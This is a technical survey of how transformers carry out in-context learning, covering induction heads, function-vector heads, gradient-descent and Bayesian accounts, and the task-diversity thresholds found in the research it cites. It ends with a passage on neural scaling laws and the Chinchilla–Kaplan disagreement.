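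Researchers disagree about how widely grokking occurs in practice, and the evidence so far favours the sceptics. The clear cases involve small datasets, many passes over the same examples, and often unusual starting weights. The studies of language models show that models learn some skills later than others, but they have not shown a large model memorising a task and generalising on it much later.

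## Which parts of a transformer carry out in-context learning

People rely on in-context learning whenever they put examples in a prompt. Researchers have traced it to particular attention heads but have disagreed about which heads matter most, mainly because they use the same name for two different measurements.

### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives on a task demonstrated by a few examples in the prompt. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the correct answer is "Cairo", which doesn't appear in the prompt.

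The other measurement involves no particular task. Language models predict later tokens better than earlier ones because they have more text to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured this improvement by comparing the average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text:

$$\Delta=L_{50}-L_{500}.$$

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) recommends renaming the "in-context learning score" the "token-loss difference" because it doesn't reliably track few-shot accuracy.

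The two measurements can diverge because ordinary text is repetitive. Once a surname has appeared in a novel, a model can often predict it later by copying, which lowers the loss but doesn't help the model find Egypt's capital. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) trained on text in which almost a third of tokens completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context.

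### How an induction head works

An attention head computes a query $q_i$ at the current position $i$ and a key $k_j$ at each position $j$ up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. Leaving out a scaling constant, its output is

$$\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m}},$$

where $v_j$ is the information available for copying at position $j$.

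An induction head uses this to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the text so far is A B C A, where each letter stands for any token.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token to the position after it. The numbers at B now also record that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the final A. Its keys encode each position's predecessor, so the query matches the key at B.
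3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the final position, which makes B a more likely prediction for the next token.

The rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore use random sequences repeated twice to find induction heads, so that the model can't rely on familiar phrases. A head's induction score, or prefix-matching score, is the average share of its attention that goes to the token it should copy. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

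Some induction heads also match tokens by meaning. Olsson and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. One induction head directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type as the current one. This made it plausible that induction heads also explain few-shot learning.

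### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Over the same period, the drop in loss from position 50 to position 500 grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A drop of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

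The models' errors also changed as you would expect if they were copying from earlier text. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had previously followed "Mrs".

One-layer models did not form induction heads or show the sudden improvement in in-context learning, because they have no earlier layer in which a head could record each token's predecessor. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training.

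Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the timing. With $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence, induction heads start to form after about

$$N\approx 574{,}000\times B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$$

training tokens. For batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, that is about 0.8 billion, whether the model has 50 million parameters or 7 billion. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986.

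The formula is less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which processed about a million tokens per step in sequences of 8,192. It gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed 1 to 3 billion. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens of training, which may explain the delay, but the formula has no term for this increase.

### Evidence that induction heads lower the loss

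Researchers test whether a head matters by disabling it in the trained model, which is called ablation. In small models made only of attention layers, Olsson and colleagues found that almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models that also had the usual per-position networks between attention layers. For their largest models, they had no ablations and at most 15 snapshots of training. They acknowledged that these models might learn many ways of combining heads across layers at the same time, and that induction heads might be only one of the results.

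Later ablations extend the evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models predict synthetic sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse, while removing other heads had little effect. But *Reading Without a Reader* found that disabling the per-position network in the top induction head's layer hurt copying at least as much as disabling the head itself, so attention is only part of the mechanism.

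Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, transplanted the induction circuit instead of removing it. They trained a 127-million-parameter model on English, reset everything tied to its vocabulary, and found that it still learned English faster than a model starting from scratch. Copying only its first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a randomly initialised model gave 79 per cent of that advantage. Replacing those six heads with random ones reduced this to 37 per cent. An induction circuit built by hand, with no copied weights, gave the full advantage. The benefit faded once models without the transplant formed their own induction heads. This is strong evidence that the circuit lowers the loss early in training, but the experiment didn't measure few-shot accuracy.

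### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. For a task such as giving antonyms, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. If the right answer became more likely, that head probably carried information about the task.

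In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they selected the 10 with the largest average effect across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs on task $t$ is its function vector:

$$v_t=\sum_{h\in\mathcal A}\bar a_h^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$. Todd and colleagues added this vector to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers, while the model processed a different prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten proper examples.

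| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x 0.3 per cent of the time without the vector and 67.7 per cent with it. The vector had much less effect when added in late layers, so it seems to trigger a computation in the layers that follow instead of supplying the answer directly.

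A function vector depends on the prompt's format as well as the task, however. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, using four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the vectors from the two formats were nearly perpendicular. In one example, an antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model produce an opening bracket. A mostly separate set of heads represented the relation more consistently across formats, but had less influence on the answers.

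### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. When they took the top 2 per cent of heads on each score, the two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. But the scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90 per cent of all heads.

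This correlation can confound an ablation study, because removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top function-vector heads when ablating induction heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt.

Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy substantially, and the gap between this effect and that of removing induction heads widened with model size. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect. Removing induction heads instead had the larger effect on the token-loss difference in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. In models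 below 160 million parameters, neither ablation changed the token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did, which fits poorly with the strong results Olsson and colleagues reported for small models.

The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures an effect on answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by scoring heads on different tasks from those they used for the ablations.

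In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split in three 3-billion-parameter designs. Their results also suggest why the measurements disagree. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, so most of the increase cancels out in the difference between the losses at positions 50 and 500. The increase from removing induction heads grew with position.

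### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads. They conjecture that learning induction helps models learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They also suggest that function-vector heads may instead combine induction with something else, but heads with low induction scores also mattered for few-shot accuracy.

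Şahin and colleagues tested whether few-shot learning depends on induction heads by training a billion-parameter model with no signal from tokens that it could predict by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in an ordinary model, and accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66 per cent. Function-vector heads still formed, however. On 34 tasks, with examples chosen so that none contained the right answer, the altered model averaged 22.1 per cent and the ordinary one 15.1 per cent. Few-shot learning therefore does not require the sudden formation of strong induction heads. Weaker induction may still help, because the altered training did not eliminate it.

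Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention by mixing short random sequences, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. They compared these with models trained on natural text alone using the same amount of compute. In the two smaller sizes, the repeated sequences made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers, but few-shot accuracy hardly changed. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had stronger induction heads and did better on simple function tasks. Removing its top induction heads lowered its score on those tasks by 19.5 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for the other model. High induction scores therefore don't show how much a model relies on those heads. The repeated sequences also replaced some of the natural text, which may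 account for some of the lost accuracy.

Architecture can make induction heads more important. Kapl and colleagues compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The standard model had 36 layers, the grown model started with four and reached 36 by duplicating some during training, and the looped model ran one block of layers twice. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in its original four layers. When they removed larger shares of induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, though function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads in all three.

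The grown and looped models also had larger token-loss differences and scored higher on school mathematics problems with worked examples in the prompt. But they predicted early tokens worse than the standard model did, and the looped model still had a higher loss at the end of the text. A larger token-loss difference can therefore partly reflect worse prediction of early tokens.

### Verdict

Induction heads pass the derivation test for small attention-only models, where researchers can read the algorithm from the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove that training stays within 19 dimensions of parameter space in a minimal task with a modified transformer. They find that the time for an induction head to form grows with the square of the context length. But in the natural-text experiments of Aoyama and colleagues,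 the heads formed in fewer training steps when contexts were longer, probably because each step then contained more tokens and more repetition. The theory therefore doesn't yet predict when induction heads form in language models.

The evidence from interventions on induction heads is unusually good because researchers have removed, transplanted and built the circuit. The role of these heads in copying is settled, as is their role in the token-loss difference in small attention-only models. Their role in that difference is partly settled for larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in those models.

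Function-vector heads are the better-supported explanation for few-shot accuracy, but this explanation is only partly settled. It passes the intervention test and holds in models with up to about 70 billion parameters. But no solvable model explains how these heads work out the task from the examples or how later layers carry it out, and nobody can predict a model's few-shot accuracy from its heads. Identifying the heads also doesn't establish what rule they implement. Researchers have proposed both Bayesian inference and a form of gradient descent.

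## What rule in-context learning follows and why training produces it

In the gradient-descent account of in-context learning, a language model fits a small internal model to the examples in the prompt. In the Bayesian account, it infers which of its training tasks the prompt matches. Much of the evidence comes from transformers trained only on regression problems, for which researchers can calculate the best possible answer to any prompt.

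### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Suppose a prompt contains $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$. A simple learner could start from a linear model with weights $w=0$ and take one gradient step on the loss $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$. At $w=0$ the gradient is $-\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives the weights $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_ix_i$ and the prediction

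$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention head can compute this sum. The example inputs serve as keys, the new input as the query and the answers as values. A linear attention head, which leaves out the usual softmax, multiplies each answer by the match $x_i\cdot x$ between its key and the query. The head's output weights can supply the factor $\eta/n$.

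For the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the query 3 and $\eta=0.4$, the head computes $\frac{0.4}{2}(2\times1\times3+4\times2\times3)=0.2\times30=6$. This is correct, since both examples follow $y=2x$. But one step gives the right answer only if the step size $\eta$ suits the inputs. If the examples are instead $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$, which follow the same rule, the head gives 2.4 instead of 6.

The construction shows only that attention could work this way, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten input dimensions and ten examples each. After rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones closely enough that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the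 Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can do no better than one gradient step.

Deeper models depart from plain gradient descent. Five linear layers did better than five gradient steps. Matching them required a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step and has two tuned numbers per layer. When inputs and answers came as separate tokens, as in ordinary text, a two-layer model matched one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer apparently copied each answer next to its input, much as a previous-token head does for an induction head. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

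### Working out which task the prompt demonstrates

The Bayesian account starts from the fact that documents are coherent. To continue a biography well, a model has to recognise that it is reading one, and that biographies tend to give a nationality after a name. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a prompt exploits the same skill. If it pairs Einstein with German and Gandhi with Indian and then names Marie Curie, the model infers what the examples share and answers "Polish". Formally, its prediction averages over tasks:

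$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{tasks}}p(\text{answer}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

Evidence for the right task multiplies with each example. If every example is three times as likely under the right task as under a rival, five examples favour it by a factor of 243. But prompts are unusual documents. Real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, and each such join can mislead the model. If each join weakens the evidence by a factor of 2, five examples favour the right task by only about 7.6, and if it weakens the evidence by more than a factor of 3, further examples could make things worse. Xie and colleagues prove that the error falls to the lowest possible level as examples accumulate, provided each example carries more information about the task than the joins can destroy. The proof assumes that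 the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly and that the prompt's task belongs to the family of tasks in that text.

Both accounts allow a model to learn slopes that were absent from training. A gradient step treats such a slope like any other. A Bayesian learner can learn any slope if its prior over slopes is a normal distribution, in which case Bayesian inference becomes ridge regression. If its prior includes only certain slopes, it can choose only among those. The table gives four learners' answers to the query 3. Both Bayesian learners assume a noise variance of 0.25, and the first assumes a slope variance of 1.

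| Rule | Examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) | Examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, $\eta=0.4$ | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Least squares | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Bayesian, any slope possible (ridge) | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Bayesian, only slopes 1 and 2.5 possible | 7.5 | 7.3 |

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of comparison with standard transformers trained on eight-dimensional regression. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more came closest to least squares. When the researchers added noise to the answers, a large model behaved like ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty at every noise level they tried.

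The match between the model's predictions and least squares isn't enough to identify its algorithm, because gradient descent also reaches the least-squares solution after enough steps. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained small probe networks to read quantities from the model's internal state. The probes could recover $\sum_i y_ix_i$ at about layer 7 and the least-squares weights at about layer 12. This suggests that the model constructs a regression solution, but several algorithms compute these same two quantities.

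### Tests on language models

Language models are not trained on regression prompts alone. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that showing a transformer can be built or trained to do something does not show that ordinary pretraining produces it. They compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with fine-tuning (further training) on the same examples.

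Their main argument is that the order of examples affects in-context learning but cannot affect full-batch gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. When they put eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, the model's output probabilities varied more than after fine-tuning with optimisers that take examples in sequence. Part of this variation may come from the architecture instead of the learning rule. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) finds that models in which each token attends only to earlier ones are more sensitive to order than models that process the prompt in both directions.

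Fine-tuning also needed far more data. With eight examples it reached 42 per cent accuracy on news topics and 49 per cent on film-review sentiment. It needed 512 examples to reach 69 and 75 per cent, which is comparable to the model's accuracy with a few examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues infer that the model probably recognises the task and draws on what it already knows, which favours the Bayesian account. Their argument from LLaMA's weights is weaker. The gradient-descent construction needs key and query matrices that are more than 99.99 per cent zeros, and LLaMA's are much denser, but many different matrices implement the same gradient step, so dense ones don't rule out gradient descent.

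Dai and colleagues made the bolder claim that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning of the language model itself. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on both a trained model and an untrained one, which cannot learn in context. The first measure was whether fine-tuning shifts the attention layers' outputs in the same direction as examples in the prompt do, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Across five datasets, the similarity averaged about 0.09 for both models. On a second measure, based on attention patterns, the trained model scored higher, at 0.22 against 0.15.

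In fine-tuning, the change to each layer also depends on the layers after it, whereas a layer processing a prompt can use only the layers before it. A version of gradient descent without this dependence on later layers raised the first similarity score from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. These results count strongly against Dai's claim, but they provide little evidence about whether the network contains a small regression model. Shen and colleagues tried only a few candidate locations for one and leave that hypothesis open.

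The Bayesian account also has trouble explaining real models. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a finding that language models violate the martingale property, under which a learner's forecasts should not drift on average as it adds examples drawn from its own predictions, provided the order of examples carries no information. Order sensitivity is less of a problem for Xie and colleagues' version, in which the model treats the prompt as one unusual document. The small models they trained on synthetic documents were also sensitive to order.

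### How many tasks training must include

Both accounts describe a model that has already been trained. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied when training produces a model that can learn new tasks. They trained transformers on fixed sets of regression tasks, varying the number of tasks in each set. Each task consisted of eight random coefficients, and each prompt gave up to 16 noisy examples.

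The best strategy for minimising training loss is to memorise the set of training tasks and work out which one the prompt comes from, as in the last row of the table. With up to about 64 tasks, the models did this and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved away from this strategy, and the effect of further training on the same tasks changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, it brought the model closer to memorising, while above it, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, which works on new tasks. At 32,768 tasks, the model had trained on about 3,900 different prompts for each task, so it had ample opportunity to memorise them.

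The model generalises here because it does not reach the lowest possible training loss. Stronger weight decay lowers the threshold and larger models raise it. A model with half the layers and half the width had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks. Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian because the model departs from the optimal prediction given its training tasks, although ridge regression is itself Bayesian if one assumes a broader set of tasks.

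### Data that favour using the context

When an item keeps the same meaning throughout training, a model can store the answer in its parameters, which researchers call in-weights learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) found three properties of data that favour reading the answer from the context instead: items appear in clusters (burstiness), many classes are rare, and meanings change from one context to another. Natural text has all three. For example, a minor character's name may occur twenty times in one novel and hardly anywhere else, so a model gains little from memorising facts about the character but benefits immediately from using the earlier pages.

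The two kinds of learning often competed in these experiments. They could coexist when item frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare, as in natural language. Chan and colleagues found in-context learning only in transformers and not in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. But Xie and colleagues found it in a recurrent network trained on their synthetic documents, so this limit probably depends on the task.

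*Contrast Matters* (2026) studies fine-tuning on real language tasks with examples of varying similarity to the question. It concludes that a context needs contrast among its examples as well as burstiness, because without contrast models may learn to copy the labels they see regardless of the question.

In-context learning can also disappear during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used synthetic data on which either in-context or in-weights learning gives correct answers. In-context learning appeared first and then gave way to in-weights learning, while the training loss kept falling. They saw this across a range of model sizes and datasets. This order is roughly the reverse of grokking, in which memorisation comes first.

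### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the diversity threshold and the fading with one formula. They assume that a model mixes two strategies. The memorising strategy $M$ knows only the training tasks, and the generalising strategy $G$ knows the distribution they came from. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

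$$\log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K.$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the loss is with memorising, and $\Delta K$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs, then use a fitted exponent $\beta$ to convert the compressed sizes into the penalty. The three fitted numbers are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

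Early in training $N$ is small, the penalty dominates, and the model generalises. Memorising fits the training tasks better, so evidence for it accumulates and can eventually outweigh the penalty. The crossover comes at

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

More tasks make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, and the exponent magnifies both effects. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the time to the crossover. With enough tasks, the crossover may lie far beyond the end of training, so the result looks like a threshold.

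Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on regression, on classification and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn, and fitted the formula's three numbers to some combinations of task count and training time. Across 72 sets of conditions, including combinations left out of the fitting, the formula explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the regression predictions and agreed with 92 per cent of the classifications. For the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97. The formula also correctly predicted that the time to the crossover would grow faster than the number of tasks, though the last two observed crossovers deviated from the predicted curve.

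In the urn experiments, models slowly drifted towards memorising even with many tasks. This contradicts Raventós and colleagues, whose regression models above the threshold only moved closer to ridge regression. If the drift is general, the threshold depends on how long the model is trained. The formula also has limits that matter for language models. It covers only two strategies, both known beforehand, and it predicts answers only for prompts from the training tasks.

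### What happens in natural-language pretraining

Ordinary text has no countable list of tasks, so nobody can check whether a language model is above the threshold. Recent work instead follows language models through pretraining with tests that distinguish between strategies. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that define endings for made-up words. In one, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. After seeing examples of other combinations, the model has to give the form of "wug" for big and many. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example, which is for big and one, gives "wug-or-um".

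Of 17 models, six clearly favored the copied answer, eight favored the correct one and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied while the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 followed the definitions.

Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through training, blocking its attention to different parts of the prompt to see which part controlled the answer. At first, the misleading ending did. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, control shifted to the word in the question that names the requested value. Accuracy on a four-way choice did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could not write the correct form unaided until about 3.6 trillion. Four of 16 series of released checkpoints ended clearly above chance.

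When a Pythia model was trained directly on the task, control and accuracy instead changed together, or accuracy changed first. This is a reason to be cautious about the regression experiments, which also train models directly on the task they test.

The results on training data fit the synthetic work better, because models learned the particular use of context that their training rewarded. A billion extra tokens of natural text containing definitions made no difference to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and penalising the heads that favour copying in a smaller model didn't produce correct answers. Training on synthetic documents that contained definitions of endings, followed by questions about them, did produce correct answers. Exercises made from rewritten real documents helped models follow newly assigned labels but didn't change their performance on the word-ending task.

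Other studies from 2026 also find that which abilities improve depends on the training data. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), training on sequences from a random grammar taught a model to recall pairs from its context but helped little on five other tasks, while training on data generated by self-play helped on all six. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that a short phase of training on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining tends to make in-context abilities appear earlier, with the exception of pattern completion.

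The regression work's general lesson, that varied data and limited capacity to memorise favour learning from the context, therefore carries over to language models better than its numbers do. Whether in-context learning also fades in these models is harder to judge. In SmolLM3, the closest example regained some of its influence late in training, but the model still ended above chance. If the formula by Wurgaft and colleagues applies at all to data as varied as the web, it would put any crossover very late.

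Nobody can yet predict which tasks a given language model will learn from a prompt. Predicting this from the Bayesian account would require a list of the tasks implicit in the model's training text. The shift of control that Yang and colleagues measured comes closer to a prediction, because no series whose accuracy stayed below chance sustained it. But it concerns one artificial task, requires access to checkpoints, and doesn't show when accuracy will rise.

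### Verdict

Both accounts can be derived in simplified settings. Gradient descent is the settled explanation for a single layer of linear attention trained on regression. Larger transformers trained on regression give nearly Bayes-optimal answers, but researchers only partly know what algorithm they use.

Researchers disagree about which rule language models follow. The gradient-descent account is not literally true, because in-context learning and fine-tuning respond differently to the order and number of examples. The Bayesian account describes task recognition well but doesn't hold exactly. Different models may also use different rules. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that different mechanisms can produce the same benchmark ability when the data differ.

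The explanation of why training produces in-context learning is partly settled. It passes the intervention test, because changing the number of training tasks or the kind of data changes what the model learns, but it passes the prediction test only on synthetic tasks, where researchers know the possible strategies beforehand.

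## Why loss falls as a power law with scale

Researchers can forecast a language model's average loss quite accurately, though they can't say in advance which tasks it will learn from a prompt. They train a range of small models, fit a simple formula to the results and extrapolate to larger models. Companies rely on such formulas to plan very expensive training runs. It is much less clear why the formulas are power laws and what sets their exponents.

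### The formula

For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the usual scaling law is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The irreducible loss $E$ would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words can follow "She opened the". The term $A/N^\alpha$ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and $B/D^\beta$ is the extra loss from having too little data. Language models are usually trained on each token only once or a few times, so $D$ also measures how long training lasts. The five constants come from fitting the formula to training runs.

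In the best-known runs, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov refitted the formula to 240 of those results and found $E=1.82$, $A=478$, $B=2{,}144$, $\alpha=0.347$ and $\beta=0.367$ (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026). At a loss of 1.82, the next token is on average as uncertain as a choice among about six equally likely tokens.

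The table applies this fit to three models. The first has the size and data of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results. The second uses the same compute but has four times the parameters and a quarter of the data. The third has ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the first, so it takes 100 times the compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
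|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.973 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.051 | 0.124 | 1.991 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Each doubling of the parameters removes about 21 per cent of the parameter term, whatever the starting size, so returns diminish steadily. Halving that term takes about 7.4 times as many parameters.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

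Training takes about $C=6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model must train on less data. Raising $N$ by 1 per cent and lowering $D$ by 1 per cent leaves the compute unchanged. It lowers the parameter term by $\alpha$ per cent of its value and raises the data term by $\beta$ per cent of its value. At the best split these changes cancel, which gives

$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^\alpha}=\beta\frac{B}{D^\beta},\qquad N_{\text{best}}\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D_{\text{best}}\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

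With the refitted exponents, the best number of parameters grows as $C^{0.51}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.49}$.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reached a very different answer, with parameters growing as $C^{0.73}$ and data as $C^{0.27}$. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would use 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended ten times as much of each. As Pearce and Song (2024) recount in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, developers followed Kaplan's rule for some years and built very large models trained on relatively little text.

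Chinchilla tested this directly. It had 70 billion parameters, while the earlier model Gopher had 280 billion, but it trained on four times as much data, so both used the same amount of compute. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks than Gopher and three other models with 175 to 530 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, it averaged 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

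Much of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and back, and which make up most of the parameters in a small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues, 2024) compared the counts for 16 models. Kaplan's method missed 93.5 per cent of the parameters in the smallest model, which has about 5 million in total, and 8.4 per cent in the largest, which has about 900 million.

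This makes models appear to grow faster than they do. From the smallest to the largest of the 16 models, the full parameter count rises 174-fold, while Kaplan's count rises about 2,500-fold. If the best parameter and token counts both actually grow as $C^{0.5}$, using Kaplan's count for both parameters and compute would make the best size appear to grow roughly as $C^{0.60}$ over the whole range, and as $C^{0.66}$ over the eight smallest models.

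Porian and colleagues traced the rest of the gap to the length of the warm-up, during which the step size gradually rises, and to optimiser settings that need to change with model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says instead that Kaplan and colleagues favoured large models trained for few steps because they extrapolated from early stages of training. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced much of the disagreement without changing the learning-rate schedule. In their two-layer transformers, parameters and data grew at almost the same rate when the parameter count included embeddings. Excluding embeddings raised the parameter exponent to 0.74, close to Kaplan's 0.73. The match is rough, because the data exponent was 0.39 rather than Kaplan's 0.27, and the parameter and data exponents should add up to about 1. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the schedule may matter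 more in deeper models.

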